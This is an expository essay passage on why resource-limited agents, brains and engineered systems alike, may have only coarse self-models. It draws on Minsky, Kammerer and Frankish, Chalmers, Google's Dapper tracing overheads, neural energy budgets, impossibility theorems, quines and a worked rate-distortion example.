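# Why capable agents may have only coarse self-knowledge: the argument from limited resources

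## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The argument from limited resources is an explanation of why people know so little about how their own minds and bodies work. On this view, accurate knowledge of one's own inner workings takes a lot of resources and seldom helps, so an agent that uses its resources well will have only a simplified picture of itself. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have proposed ideas of this kind. If the argument is sound, it applies to any agent with limited resources, whether evolved or engineered.

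Someone can likewise drive a car well for decades with a wheel, some pedals and a few dials, and never learn how the engine turns fuel into motion. Walking is similar, except that the machine is the walker's own body. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1984), in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, suggested that readers watch themselves change direction on foot. A rower can turn a boat by pulling harder on one side, but a walker who merely took a longer step on one side would topple toward the outside of the turn. Instead, people tip themselves in advance, start to fall toward the inside, and catch the fall with the next step, which carries them off in the new direction. Hundreds of muscles, bones and joints work together to do this, while the walker only has to think of where to go.

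### The argument step by step

In its simplest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Detailed self-monitoring uses scarce resources.
2. Most of the detail would not improve action.
3. Design pressure removes what costs more than it returns.
4. So efficient agents have coarse self-models.

Design pressure here means whatever favors some designs over others. For animals, that is mainly natural selection. For artificial systems, it is training (the automatic process that adjusts a system until it performs well) or an engineer's choices.

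The argument concerns resource-bounded agents, which have limited energy, time, memory and computation and give something up whenever they use them. An agent without such limits could monitor everything about itself and lose nothing. Information is useful in the sense that matters for Premise 2, or control-relevant, if it would change what the agent does and so affect how well it does. Premise 2 is that most facts about an agent's inner workings are not control-relevant. Some clearly are, such as whether an animal is hungry or exhausted. An animal that could not tell would soon be in trouble, so the argument gives no reason to expect ignorance of that sort.

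Each premise could fail for a particular system. Monitoring may take few resources. In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish (2023) point out that a personal computer easily keeps track of how much memory it is using and when its files changed. Detailed self-knowledge may be useful, since, as Minsky conceded, someone who knows how a thing works is better at repairing it and finding new uses for it. Design pressure may also miss good options. Kammerer and Frankish remark that evolution and culture do not always find the best solution, and they would find it strange if human introspection already picked out every useful pattern in our mental states. The conclusion therefore describes what to expect in general, and how strongly to expect it varies from one system to another.

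### Self-models, grain and introspection

A self-model is the information that a system holds about itself and uses to predict, control or describe itself. It need not be a replica of the system. Minsky's 1965 paper *Matter, Mind and Models* defines one object as a model of another, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use it to answer the questions that interest them about the other. With a self-model, the observer and the object being modelled are the same system. Whether a self-model is good therefore depends on which questions the system has to answer. A person's knowledge of their own legs, for example, lets them judge fairly well whether they can jump a ditch, but not which muscle contracts first.

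The grain of a self-model is how finely it distinguishes the system's states. A coarse model lumps many states together. Kammerer and Frankish distinguish between how a system groups its own states and how it characterises them. Two systems would differ in grouping if one told emotions from moods and the other put both in a single class. A system could also tell two kinds of state apart but register them only as "this type" and "that type", with no idea what either is. Grain, as used here, concerns only grouping.

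A coarse self-model most obviously leaves out implementation details, meaning how the system's states are physically or computationally produced. In a brain, these details involve neurons and the junctions between them, called synapses. In an artificial neural network, they involve weights, the numbers fixed by training, and activations, the values the network computes using those weights as it runs.

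Introspection is narrower than self-knowledge. Kammerer and Frankish provisionally define it as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states so that the information can guide its current behaviour. The system does not have to recognise the states as mental. A person who notices a strong temptation to start an argument, and leaves the room, has introspected in this sense. Kammerer and Frankish exclude a scientist who works out their own mental states from brain scans, because with present technology the results would not usually come in a form that could guide what the scientist is doing.

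In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, Daniel Stoljar objects that this definition is much too broad. He parodies it with "bistrospection", the process by which a system represents local restaurants in a way that can guide its behaviour. Many processes would count as bistrospection, and studying a hundred of them would teach us nothing about the next. He also doubts that the definition excludes the scientist, who could, in some unusual case, act on the scans at once. His own definition requires that the states be conscious and that the process be distinctive, meaning different from the perception and inference people use to work out what is going on in someone else.

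The generous definition is less of a problem for the argument from limited resources than Stoljar fears. He objects that the cases it covers do not form a natural class, but the argument does not need them to, because getting information about oneself uses resources and brings benefits whatever process supplies it. His demand for a distinctive process is relevant to a separate question, which is whether a system has privileged access to itself, meaning that it can learn about its own states in a way that outsiders with the same evidence cannot match. A system might have a great deal of accurate information about itself and still lack privileged access, if it acquired all of that information as an observer would.

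### Coarse, false, missing and unreportable

People who discuss poor self-knowledge often run together four conditions, and the argument supports them to very different degrees.

A coarse self-model can be accurate and useful. Krzysztof Dołęga's *Models of introspection vs introspective devices* describes a small artificial network that Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans presented in 2010. One part of it learns a perceptual task, such as telling whether a visual stimulus is present. A connected part compares the inputs and outputs of the perceptual part, unit by unit, and uses the mismatches to place a high or a low bet that the answer is right. The betting part does not copy the content of the states it monitors, and its output only separates answers worth a high bet from those worth a low one. Even so, Dołęga reports that the network closely matches human performance on both the task and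 the bets. The example does not show whether a more detailed self-model would have required too many resources.

A coarse self-model is different from a false one. A fuel gauge with three marks is coarse but may be perfectly accurate, while a gauge that reads "full" when the tank is half empty is wrong however many marks it has. Kammerer and Frankish allow for introspective systems that radically mischaracterise the states they detect, and suggest that some of these errors might even help the creature. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2018) illustrates the difference between a gap and an error with his computer. He might have no idea how its processes work at the physical level, yet they do not strike him as non-physical. Limited resources easily explain why a self-model leaves something out, but an error needs a further reason, because saving resources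 does not by itself favour a wrong entry over a blank.

A system can also lack a self-model entirely, or lack one for a certain kind of state. Kammerer and Frankish note that a vast range of possible minds do not need introspection and could not use its results. The premises also lead to this case, since an efficient agent will have no self-model if even the least demanding one takes more resources than its benefits justify. Humans seem to have some gaps of this kind. Mental arithmetic probably takes more energy than daydreaming, but people cannot detect the difference by introspection, and they cannot tell by introspection the hour at which they formed a given belief.

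The walker who turns a corner may illustrate a fourth condition, in which the system has detailed information but cannot report it. The circuits that keep someone upright through a turn presumably need a lot of moment-to-moment information about the body's position and movement. That information belongs to the self-model in the broad sense, since the system uses it to control itself. It is not introspective on the definition above, because Kammerer and Frankish assume that the results of introspection are accessible to the whole system and can be used in reasoning. This makes the argument harder to test. When people cannot describe how they do something, an investigator has to find out whether the information is absent or merely unavailable for speech, and only absence supports the argument.

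### The neuralist and the controller

Kammerer and Frankish use imaginary creatures to suggest that introspection could use categories other than the human ones. The human categories can seem to be the only ones possible because human self-knowledge is the only kind anyone has from the inside. One of these creatures, the neuralist, introspects in the terms of neuroscience. Where a person might notice a mood, the neuralist notices the dopamine level in its limbic system (a set of brain structures involved in emotion) or the firing rate of some pathway. The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Churchland, who thought future humans could learn to introspect this way.

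The controller introspects only what it is able to do. A person may find the belief that 3336 is the code of their credit card, whereas the controller finds that it can pay and withdraw money. A person faced with an aggressive stranger realises that they are very frightened, whereas the controller registers that it can no longer walk straight or talk back but can still run away.

If the resource argument is right, neuralists should be rare, because they spend resources representing implementation details, most of which would not change what they do. The controller is close to the opposite extreme, with a self-model that contains only control-relevant information. Humans fall somewhere between, describing themselves in terms of beliefs, fears and wants rather than neurons or bare abilities. Kammerer and Frankish leave open whether the neuralist's or the controller's way of introspecting could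 be efficient.

Their examples also show that a self-model's vocabulary doesn't determine how fine-grained it is. A neuralist that registered only "dopamine high" or "dopamine low" would have a coarser self-model than most people do, despite its scientific terms, and a controller might track thousands of separate abilities. The argument is about how much a self-model contains, so it does little to explain why the human one is in terms of beliefs and feelings, or why it includes any convictions about what those things are made of.

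### Where the idea comes from

Minsky had much of the idea by 1965, in a paper he had been revising since about 1954. He wanted to explain why people become confused when they ask how mind and body are related. He proposed that they consult a model of themselves that has two loosely connected parts, one for the body as a physical object and one for goals, meanings and social life. He saw no logical obstacle to a machine having a complete description of itself, so in his account a self-model may be simplified for practical reasons, but logic does not require it. He also expected intelligent machines to be as confused and stubborn about consciousness and free will as humans are.

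Minsky's 1984 afterword to *True Names* connects the idea to how people use their minds. In this science-fiction story, people act inside a computer network through symbols that resemble magic, and Minsky thought that people run their own minds in much the same way. An icon on a screen shows how to use a program but not how the program works. He described consciousness as parts of the mind that specialise in using other parts and know little about their mechanisms.

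The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a related comparison, tracing the belief in a non-physical mind to a "user illusion", a term for the simplified picture that a computer presents to its user. In 2013 the neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposed that the brain has an attention schema, a simplified model of its own attention, and that people's claims to be aware of things derive from it.

Chalmers brought these proposals together in 2018 as answers to the meta-problem of consciousness, which is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. The hard problem, which he had earlier made famous, is to explain why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to conscious experience. When people say they cannot see how consciousness could be physical, they are producing behaviour that a neural or computational mechanism can in principle explain. Chalmers asks for an explanation in "topic-neutral"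 terms, which roughly means without mentioning consciousness, and for some account of how systems with these intuitions came to exist. The resource argument could be part of that account. He explores it by imagining a robot that can see, attend and monitor itself. He argues that any intelligent system needs some representation of its own states, but the robot's relations to the things it sees are very complicated, and it may have little need to model them in full.

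Minsky's cases come from daily life and Chalmers's robot is imaginary, so neither measures how many resources self-monitoring uses or how much it helps. Their reasoning makes the premises plausible, but most of the support for them has to come from other work.

### Why it matters

If the argument succeeds, it explains poor self-knowledge without supposing a special inner faculty with peculiar blind spots or a mental substance that physical description cannot reach. A person's ignorance of their own neurons would be no more a sign of something supernatural than a driver's ignorance of the engine. Minsky concluded in 1965 that the strength of someone's convictions about mind and matter is evidence only about that person's model of themselves. Someone who believes in a non-physical mind can still accept all this, since such a mind might have a coarse self-model too. But they can no longer argue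 that nothing physical is there because they find nothing physical when they look inward.

Philosophers dispute how much more than this the argument can do. Frankish and Kammerer are both illusionists, who hold that the felt quality of experience is a kind of introspective illusion. Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, maintains that once we have explained all our intuitions about consciousness, nothing is left to explain. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is real and that explaining people's judgements about it will not dissolve the hard problem, though he hopes such an explanation will shed light on the problem. White (2020), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts even that.

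## What detailed self-monitoring costs

The first premise of the argument is that detailed self-monitoring uses scarce resources. A system has to detect an internal state, carry the result to wherever it will be used, store it and interpret it. These steps take time, so the result describes the system as it was a moment earlier. They can also disturb the states being monitored.

Neuroscientists have estimated the resources brains use for signals of any kind, and software engineers have measured the resources a large computer system uses to record its own activity. This section begins with the software because the engineers measured self-monitoring directly.

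### Monitoring a large software system

When someone types a query into a search engine, thousands of machines may work on the answer, and an engineer who notices a slow response may have no idea which machine caused it. Google built Dapper to find out. It follows individual requests from machine to machine and records when each step began and ended, which engineers call tracing. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system after more than two years of use and gives figures for most of its overhead.

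Detecting events took Dapper little time. Creating and closing the record of one step took about 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and adding a short note to it took about 40. Writing the records to disk was the most demanding operation. Dapper grouped the writes and ran them in the background, but they could still slow down programs that handled many requests.

To see how much this mattered, Sigelman and colleagues traced different shares of the requests on a web search cluster and measured the average delay and the throughput (work done per second).

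| Share of requests traced | Change in average delay | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| All | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.40% | −0.73% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.38% | −0.30% |
| 1 in 8 | +4.12% | −0.23% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.12% | −0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.20% | −0.06% |

The experimental error was 2.5% for delay and 0.15% for throughput, so the last two rows of the table show no detectable effect. Google's first production version traced about one request in 1,024. Busy services lost little, because any pattern worth noticing would turn up thousands of times. Services with little traffic could miss rare events at that rate, but they could trace every request without too much overhead. Google was therefore moving to a scheme that aimed for a fixed number of traces per second. Open-source tools that follow Dapper's design, such as Zipkin and Jaeger, also let engineers record only a fraction of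 requests. The percentages in the table come from 2010 hardware.

Sampling saves resources without making the records coarse. Dapper recorded a few requests in detail and the rest not at all. Limited resources are therefore a reason to expect an agent to have less information about itself, but that information could be coarse and continuous or detailed and occasional. An argument for coarse self-models in particular needs a further reason why sampling would be inadequate, such as the agent's need to know its current state at every moment.

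Detailed monitoring also requires storage. Even after sampling, Google's machines produced more than a terabyte of trace data a day, and engineers wanted to keep it for at least two weeks. The Dapper team added a second round of sampling to limit how much reached the central store. If the machines were recording one request in 1,024, recording everything would have produced about a thousand terabytes a day. The team also tried an index that let engineers look up traces by machine, but dropped it as a separate index because too few people used it to justify the space. This is a small example of the third premise, since the designers removed self-information that wasn't useful enough to justify the resources it required.

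The records also arrived late. Half reached the central store within 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time the slowest 2% could take many hours. Engineers who needed fresher data could query individual machines and get it within seconds, but without the diagrams of the whole system.

Monitoring can disturb the system being monitored. Dapper could have attached its trace data to the replies that machines send each other, but those replies were often smaller than ten kilobytes, while a trace could contain thousands of records. The trace data would have been much larger than the replies and distorted the network behaviour under study, so Dapper sent it separately. The 16.3% in the first row of the table is also a disturbance, because the tool was lengthening the delays it was meant to help investigate.

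Full tracing caused a slowdown that mattered for a search engine, because users notice delays, but it was far from ruinous. Sigelman and colleagues accept that a valuable tracing system could justify some loss of performance. They kept the overhead very low partly because they expected teams to resist an unproven tool that slowed their services.

### The energy price of a neural signal

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, as Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) note in *The metabolic costs of cognition*. Its cells are powered by ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along its output fibre, the axon, and releases chemicals at its synapses. During signalling, charged particles flow through the cell membranes, and the cells use ATP to pump them back.

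Sending even a small amount of information takes a lot of energy. In the blowfly's retina, sending one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) across a chemical synapse takes about 10,000 ATP molecules, and sending it by spikes takes between one and ten million. Both figures are far above the minimum that physics requires.

In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated that spikes use 47% of the signalling energy in rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. The effects of spikes on receiving cells use another 34%. The BioNumbers database entry *ATP usage on signaling in rodents* reproduces part of their calculation. Each spike uses about 700 million ATP molecules, so a neuron firing four times a second uses about 2.85 billion a second for signalling. Attwell and Laughlin concluded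 that a brain would save energy by having no more than about 15% of its neurons active at once.

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, adapted these figures to the human neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses than those of rats, about 17,500 each, so he put the price of a spike at 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times the rat's. He then worked out how many spikes the cortex can afford:

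1. The cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute, judging by how much glucose it consumes.
2. About half of this, 1.7 × 10²¹, pays for pumping charged particles across membranes.
3. Most of the pumping, 1.3 × 10²¹, only keeps neurons and their supporting cells ready to respond.
4. About 3.9 × 10²⁰ is left for spikes, which 19 billion neurons have to share.

The result is an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one every six seconds. Neurons engaged in a task can fire much faster. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in a fifth of a second, the cortex can sustain such a signal in only about one neuron in 312 at any time, with the others silent.

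Lennie's average may be too low. It rose to 0.94 spikes per second when he chose extreme values for his assumptions, all favouring low energy use per spike, and a later estimate based on brain scans is about 1.2. Estimates of how the energy is divided have also changed. In the budget that Jamadar and colleagues report, spikes themselves use only 9% of grey matter's energy, while transmission at synapses uses 49%. On all of these estimates, signalling takes a great deal of energy, and a brain could not keep most of its neurons highly active at once.

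*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) estimates that neurons in the cortex use about 0.1 watts for computation and about 3.5 watts for communication, meaning sending results over long distances. A preliminary version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at a little over 20 times as much. The ratio depends on which processes count as computing, so the exact number is not very reliable. Computer hardware also uses much more energy to move data than to compute with it. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two numbers from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

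If these comparisons are even roughly right, self-monitoring uses energy mainly to carry information from one place to another. A circuit that checks its neighbours and acts on the result locally would use little energy, while one that sends everything it finds to a distant centre would use a lot. This favours detailed monitoring in many separate places and short summaries wherever the brain brings information together. It also fits the case of the walker, whose balance circuits may use much information that the walker cannot put into words. The energy figures are therefore much better evidence for a coarse self-model at the centre, which is the part that people can report, than for one throughout the brain.

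### A rough price for reporting every neuron

Lennie's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much energy it would take for every neuron in the cortex to report all its spikes to one central place, though this estimate is not a published result.

Suppose first that each neuron grows an extra 100-millimetre branch of axon leading to the centre. The average neuron already has about that much axon within the cortex, and sending a spike along it takes about a third of the spike's energy. The extra branch would therefore raise the energy used by each spike by about a third. Spikes account for roughly 13% of the cortex's energy use, so the increase would be about 4% for the cortex and 2% for the whole brain.

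Space would be a bigger problem. Nineteen billion fibres, each 0.3 thousandths of a millimetre thick, would make a cable about four centimetres across even if packed without gaps. A 100-millimetre length of that cable would fill about 130 cubic centimetres, more than a quarter of the volume of the cortex.

Suppose instead that each neuron has its own relay neuron, which fires whenever the first one does. The relay spikes would add another 13% to the cortex's energy use, and keeping the relay neurons ready to fire would add about 28%, which is about twice the energy the cortex now uses for spikes. Together they would raise the cortex's energy use by roughly 40% and the brain's by roughly 18%.

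One version uses nine times as much energy as the other, and the brain could power the one that uses less if it were worth having. Neither version includes the work of receiving about three billion spikes a second and using them. They also don't monitor the relays or the centre, which are part of the brain too.

Jamadar and colleagues report that goal-directed thinking uses only about 5% more energy than rest, but this doesn't show that better introspection would need little extra energy. The 5% measures what happens when a brain switches between activities using the machinery it already has, with some regions becoming more active as others become less so. Finer introspection might need extra tissue that, like the relay neurons, would use energy whether or not anyone was introspecting. Lennie reasoned that because the brain's total consumption hardly varies with mental activity, its regions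 must share a limited supply. The main evolutionary disadvantage of better self-monitoring is therefore the energy needed to grow and maintain the machinery, which could have supported something else.

### Making sense of the signals

Even if all these signals reached one place, something would still have to interpret them, and Minsky thought this was the main obstacle. He asked readers to imagine a clear view of the trillion connections in their own brains, and pointed out that scientists with powerful microscopes had looked at such networks for years without working out what they do. He thought someone who could hear the signals in their own spinal cord while walking would also fail to understand them.

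Minsky had a real example for the spinal cord, because biofeedback devices make some bodily signals visible or audible. People can use them to learn a skill faster, such as walking on an injured leg. By his account, though, they gain control without learning how the circuits work. Scientists who study movement had recorded such signals for decades, but what they understood came from three centuries of work in mechanics and about one century of control engineering.

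Google's engineers had a milder version of the same problem. Sigelman and colleagues report that even the most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about what was slowing down a search. Dapper's records helped, but engineers could use them to diagnose the slowest searches only after someone wrote a program to work out which chain of steps had determined the total delay.

Minsky's examples show that raw signals mean little to a system that cannot interpret them, but not that a brain could not acquire that ability. The optic nerve contains about a million fibres, and people see a room full of furniture without effort because a large part of the cortex processes vision and has their whole lives to learn how. A brain that treated its own activity the same way might understand it fairly well, but it would need a comparable amount of tissue. Interpretation is plausibly the part of detailed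 self-knowledge that uses the most resources, and it is the only part for which nobody offers a figure.

### Why a complete self-model is impossible

Some writers go further than the first premise and claim that complete self-knowledge is impossible, whatever resources an agent has. A counting argument shows that they are right about one kind of completeness.

A computer with 1,000 bits of memory, each either 0 or 1, can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different states. Suppose it sets aside 400 bits for a record of its own state and uses the other 600 to do its work. The record can take only 2⁴⁰⁰ different forms, so many states must share the same record, and the computer cannot tell them apart from the record alone. A larger record has the same problem unless it takes up the whole memory, in which case the record is simply the state itself and no memory is left to use it.

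People sometimes make the same point with a map. A perfectly detailed map of a country, laid on the ground there, would have to include a picture of itself, which would include a smaller picture, and so on forever. A real map has to stop at some level of detail because ink and paper are limited.

The record is also hard to keep current. Writing an entry changes the machine's state, so even an entry that covers everything else is out of date, because it omits that change.

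The counting argument assumes that the machine can reach all of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and some machines cannot. If the two halves of a machine's memory always run the same calculation in step, each half is a complete and current record of the whole machine. Such a machine wastes half its memory on the duplicate, so this exception covers only systems that leave much of their capacity unused. An agent that makes full use of a finite memory cannot have a complete self-model. The argument does not apply to an infinite system, because an infinite collection can match one of its own parts item for item.

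Self-prediction also has limits of a different kind. Suppose an agent predicts which of two buttons it will press, then always presses the other one. Its predictions will always be wrong. Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem later extended this conclusion to nearly all interesting questions about what programs do. These results apply to methods that must work in every case, so an agent can still be right about itself nearly all the time. For example, someone who has had coffee every morning for ten years can safely predict that they will have it tomorrow.

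Time is another limit. An agent can't predict what it will do by simulating itself step by step, because the simulation is one of the things it is doing. The simulated agent would have to run a simulation too, and the calculation would never catch up with the present, let alone get ahead of it. To predict its own behavior, the agent has to take shortcuts that leave out some of the detail.

In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy collected theorems of this sort. They describe David Wolpert's work on any device that observes, predicts or controls the universe while being part of it. A later extension of that work concludes that nothing inside the universe can model all of it. They also present their own result, that no agent can be perfectly self-aware, but they only sketch a proof and label it as a sketch. They warn that some of the collected theorems are too narrow or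 rest on hidden assumptions that limit where they apply.

The impossibility theorems imply little about how coarse a self-model has to be. The computer with 1,000 bits could use 500 of them to keep a perfect record of the other 500 without contradicting any theorem. That record would cover half of the computer in complete detail, a far larger share than people know of their own brains. An explanation of human ignorance based on impossibility therefore has to account for a very large gap between the self-knowledge that logic permits and the self-knowledge people have.

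Some of the results in the survey set a lower limit on self-knowledge. Under the law of requisite variety, a controller can reduce the variety in a system's behaviour only as far as its own complexity allows. For example, a thermostat that can only switch the heating on or off cannot manage humidity. Under the good regulator theorem, the simplest optimal controller must behave like a model of the system it controls. The model can lump states together if it preserves the relations that matter for control. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem is about optimal control, and that a controller can be good enough without being optimal. An agent that controls itself therefore needs a self-model at least as detailed as the job requires, and how much detail the job requires depends on the benefits of having it.

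### How a program can contain its own source code

A program can contain a full description of itself. One example is a quine, a program that prints its own complete source code without reading it from a file. Quines are named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and programmers write them for fun.

The trick also works in English. Consider this instruction:

Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

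Anyone who follows the instruction will print exactly that instruction. It has two parts, a rule and a piece of text that describes the rule. It uses the text twice, once as something to carry out and once as something to quote, and the complete description appears only when someone follows the rule. The instruction does not contain a full copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on, as with the map.

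Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, generalises the trick. Take any task that a program could perform on the text of a program together with some further input, such as counting the program's lines or looking for errors in it. Write f(p, y) for the result of performing the task on program p with input y. Then there is a program e that performs this task on its own text, so that running e on y gives f(e, y). The proof takes three steps:

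1. For any program p, let s(p) be the program that takes an input y and runs p on the pair (p, y). Producing the text of s(p) from the text of p is a mechanical job.
2. Write a program q that takes a pair (p, y), works out the text of s(p), and then computes f(s(p), y).
3. Let e be s(q). Given y, e runs q on the pair (q, y), which computes f(s(q), y). Since s(q) is e, the result is f(e, y).

This does not conflict with the counting argument, because a program's source code is fixed, while its state changes from moment to moment. The memory only has to hold one text, which may be short, rather than distinguish between 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible source codes. A program with its own code and a record of its inputs can also work out what state it was in earlier, if it has enough memory and time. But it cannot, in general, predict its future states faster than by running, and Turing's result applies to it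 as much as to any other program.

A self-model can include a small description of how the system is built that stays accurate for a long time, but a description of what every part is doing now is large and goes out of date at once. Neuroscientists, for example, know how neurons work but cannot feel which of their own neurons are firing.

### How little anyone has measured

The main weakness of the first premise is that the people who rely on it seldom measure the resources self-monitoring uses. The energy figures come from scientists studying how the brain represents the world, and they apply to spikes of every kind. Sigelman and colleagues did measure self-monitoring, but in a system that Google's engineers designed for their own purposes, so their results don't show whether trained neural networks would need similar resources.

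People who doubt the argument from limited resources have modest improvements in mind, such as being able to tell how tired one really is, or when one formed a belief. None of them thinks people ought to be aware of each neuron, so an estimate for reporting every neuron doesn't address their doubt. The modest improvements might need very little extra tissue, in which case limited resources would not explain why people lack them. To settle this, someone would have to find out how much more energy or tissue a slightly finer self-model takes. This would be fairly easy with the small betting network from the previous section, because an experimenter could enlarge the part that monitors and count the extra units and connections, but nobody can yet say which tissue to count in a brain.

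## How much self-information is worth paying for

A more detailed self-model is worth having if the extra detail improves the agent's actions enough to justify the resources it uses. The argument's second premise is that most of the detail would not, and its third is that design pressure removes anything that isn't worth the resources it uses. Minsky defended the second premise in everyday terms. Decision theory and information theory can quantify it, at least in simple cases.

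### Minsky's argument from usefulness

In his 1984 afterword, Minsky argued that knowing something is no use to us unless it helps tell us what to do. He thought conscious minds take this so much for granted that it sounds foolish to say. Our minds evolved to meet needs such as nutrition, comfort, defence and reproduction, so we see things in terms of their uses. For example, we can hardly see a hammer as anything but something to hammer with.

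He imagined an architect who invents a new way of getting from one place to another that looks nothing like a door. If the architect adds a waist-high knob or an "EXIT" sign, every visitor will know what to do, even though the mechanism doesn't work like a door. The misleading knob does no harm as long as nobody's decisions depend on the mechanism. For the same reason, selection for usefulness would not remove a false belief about one's own workings, although this does not explain how the belief arises.

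Minsky doubted that people could make sense of their own wiring, partly because he pictured the mind as a large collection of specialised parts, perhaps a hundred kinds of computer, each with its own way of representing things. The fewer things two parts do, the less likely it is that anything in one corresponds to anything in the other. For example, someone deciding how to get to the shops can walk, drive or go tomorrow. None of these options involves the timing of a signal to the calf muscle, so a report about that timing could not change the decision.

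Minsky allowed exceptions for repair and new uses. A person with an injured leg may start to theorise about walking for the first time, asking what to push and against what. Someone stuck on a hard problem may wonder why they can't concentrate and how they usually manage it. Minsky noticed that people tend to feel confused at these moments, when they come closest to understanding their own minds. He thought that even then they learn very little about the underlying processes.

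The principle that knowledge needs a use is close to a truism, and it does not show that knowledge of one's own mechanisms has few uses. People also learn a great deal about the outside world that they never use, and Minsky remarked that we know less about the insides of our minds than about our surroundings. His argument needs a reason why people would neglect the inside in particular. A plausible one is that most inner parts work without attention. The heart beats without any guidance, whereas people have to deal with rivers and rivals that do not behave to suit them.

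### Putting a price on information

Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected reward from an agent's best action after receiving it, minus the expected reward from its best action without it. Knowing how tired she is has value for a hiker who is deciding whether to turn back, but it has no value for that decision once she has decided to turn back. Information is control-relevant if its value is greater than zero.

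To compare value with price, let X be the agent's internal state and T a summary of X that reaches whatever part of the agent makes the decision. The agent does best with the summary that maximises

expected reward − c × I(X;T)

where c is the price of one bit, in units of reward, and I(X;T) is the mutual information between state and summary. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the summary reduces uncertainty about the state. This is a form of rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to work out how far a message can be compressed for a given amount of error. Here the error that matters is lost reward.

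Treating every bit as using the same resources is a simplification, because a brain uses far more energy to send a bit by spikes than across one synapse, and it has to maintain the machinery even when it is idle. But the formula still shows what the second premise requires: the best summary leaves out a detail when the reward that detail adds is smaller than the value of the resources it uses.

### Eight processor cores

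Suppose a computer has eight processor cores, each equally likely to be hot or cool, independently of the others. It should slow down if five or more are hot and carry on otherwise, and it scores 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. Of the 256 possible patterns of hot and cool, 93 have at least five hot cores. With no report about its cores, the computer's best policy is never to slow down, which is right 63.7% of the time.

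With a single flag that goes up when five or more cores are hot, the agent will be right every time. The flag carries 0.945 bits rather than a full bit because it is down more often than up. A full log of all eight cores carries 8 bits but doesn't improve the agent's choices, since none of them depends on which cores are hot. The flag is therefore better than the log at any price per bit above zero, and better than no report when the price is below about 0.38.

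If the task is instead diagnosis, the computer has to name the state of every core, and it earns 1/8 for each correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. With the flag, the best policy is to answer "all hot" when the flag is up and "all cool" when it is down, which scores 0.637 on average. With the log, the computer scores 1.

| Report | Bits | Score for slowing down | Score for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
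| None | 0 | 0.637 | 0.50 |
| One flag | 0.945 | 1.00 | 0.637 |
| Full log | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Of these reports, the flag is best for diagnosis when c is between about 0.051 and 0.145 per bit. Below that range the log is best, and above it it is best to have no report. Each limit is the gain in score divided by the extra bits needed. The flag adds 0.137 to the score for 0.945 bits, and going from the flag to the log adds another 0.363 for about seven more. The cores are identical in both tasks, so the right level of detail depends on the task and c, and nobody could determine it from the machine alone.

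The formula also allows less obvious summaries, such as eight unreliable sensors, one on each core. If each is right 70% of the time, together they carry about as much information as the flag, but they score 0.70 for diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.05 per bit, the best possible summary consists of sensors that are right about 85% of the time. It scores 0.69 after the penalty, compared with 0.60 for the log and 0.59 for the flag. An agent that needs to know a little about everything can therefore do better with unreliable readings of every part than with an accurate reading of one overall feature. Limited resources can make self-knowledge unreliable without making it coarse, just as Google's engineers saved resources by sampling. This point is weaker for real hardware, because an unreliable sensor may need as much wiring as a reliable one.

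An agent usually has more than one task. Suppose the computer mostly has to decide whether to slow down but sometimes has to diagnose its cores, and must choose one kind of report in advance. At 0.01 per bit, the log does better than the flag only if diagnosis makes up more than about 19% of occasions. At 0.05, it does better only if diagnosis is nearly all the computer does. A rare task can justify a detailed report only if the detail takes very few resources or the task matters a great deal.

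### What the good regulator theorem proves

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves less than its title and popular summaries suggest. People often rely on its result, the good regulator theorem, to argue that an agent that controls itself must have some model of itself, whatever resources that takes.

In the proof, a system takes one of several states at random, with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds to the state, and the state and response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcome, which measures how spread out the outcomes are, is as low as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state in the same way.

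The proof starts with a regulator that, in one state, sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. If it always chose the response leading to whichever outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would be less spread out, so the original regulator was not optimal. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of them gets one outcome five times in six and another the rest of the time, an entropy of 0.65 bits. Without the coin, the outcome is always the same and the entropy is zero. An optimal regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count that as unnecessary complexity and exclude it.

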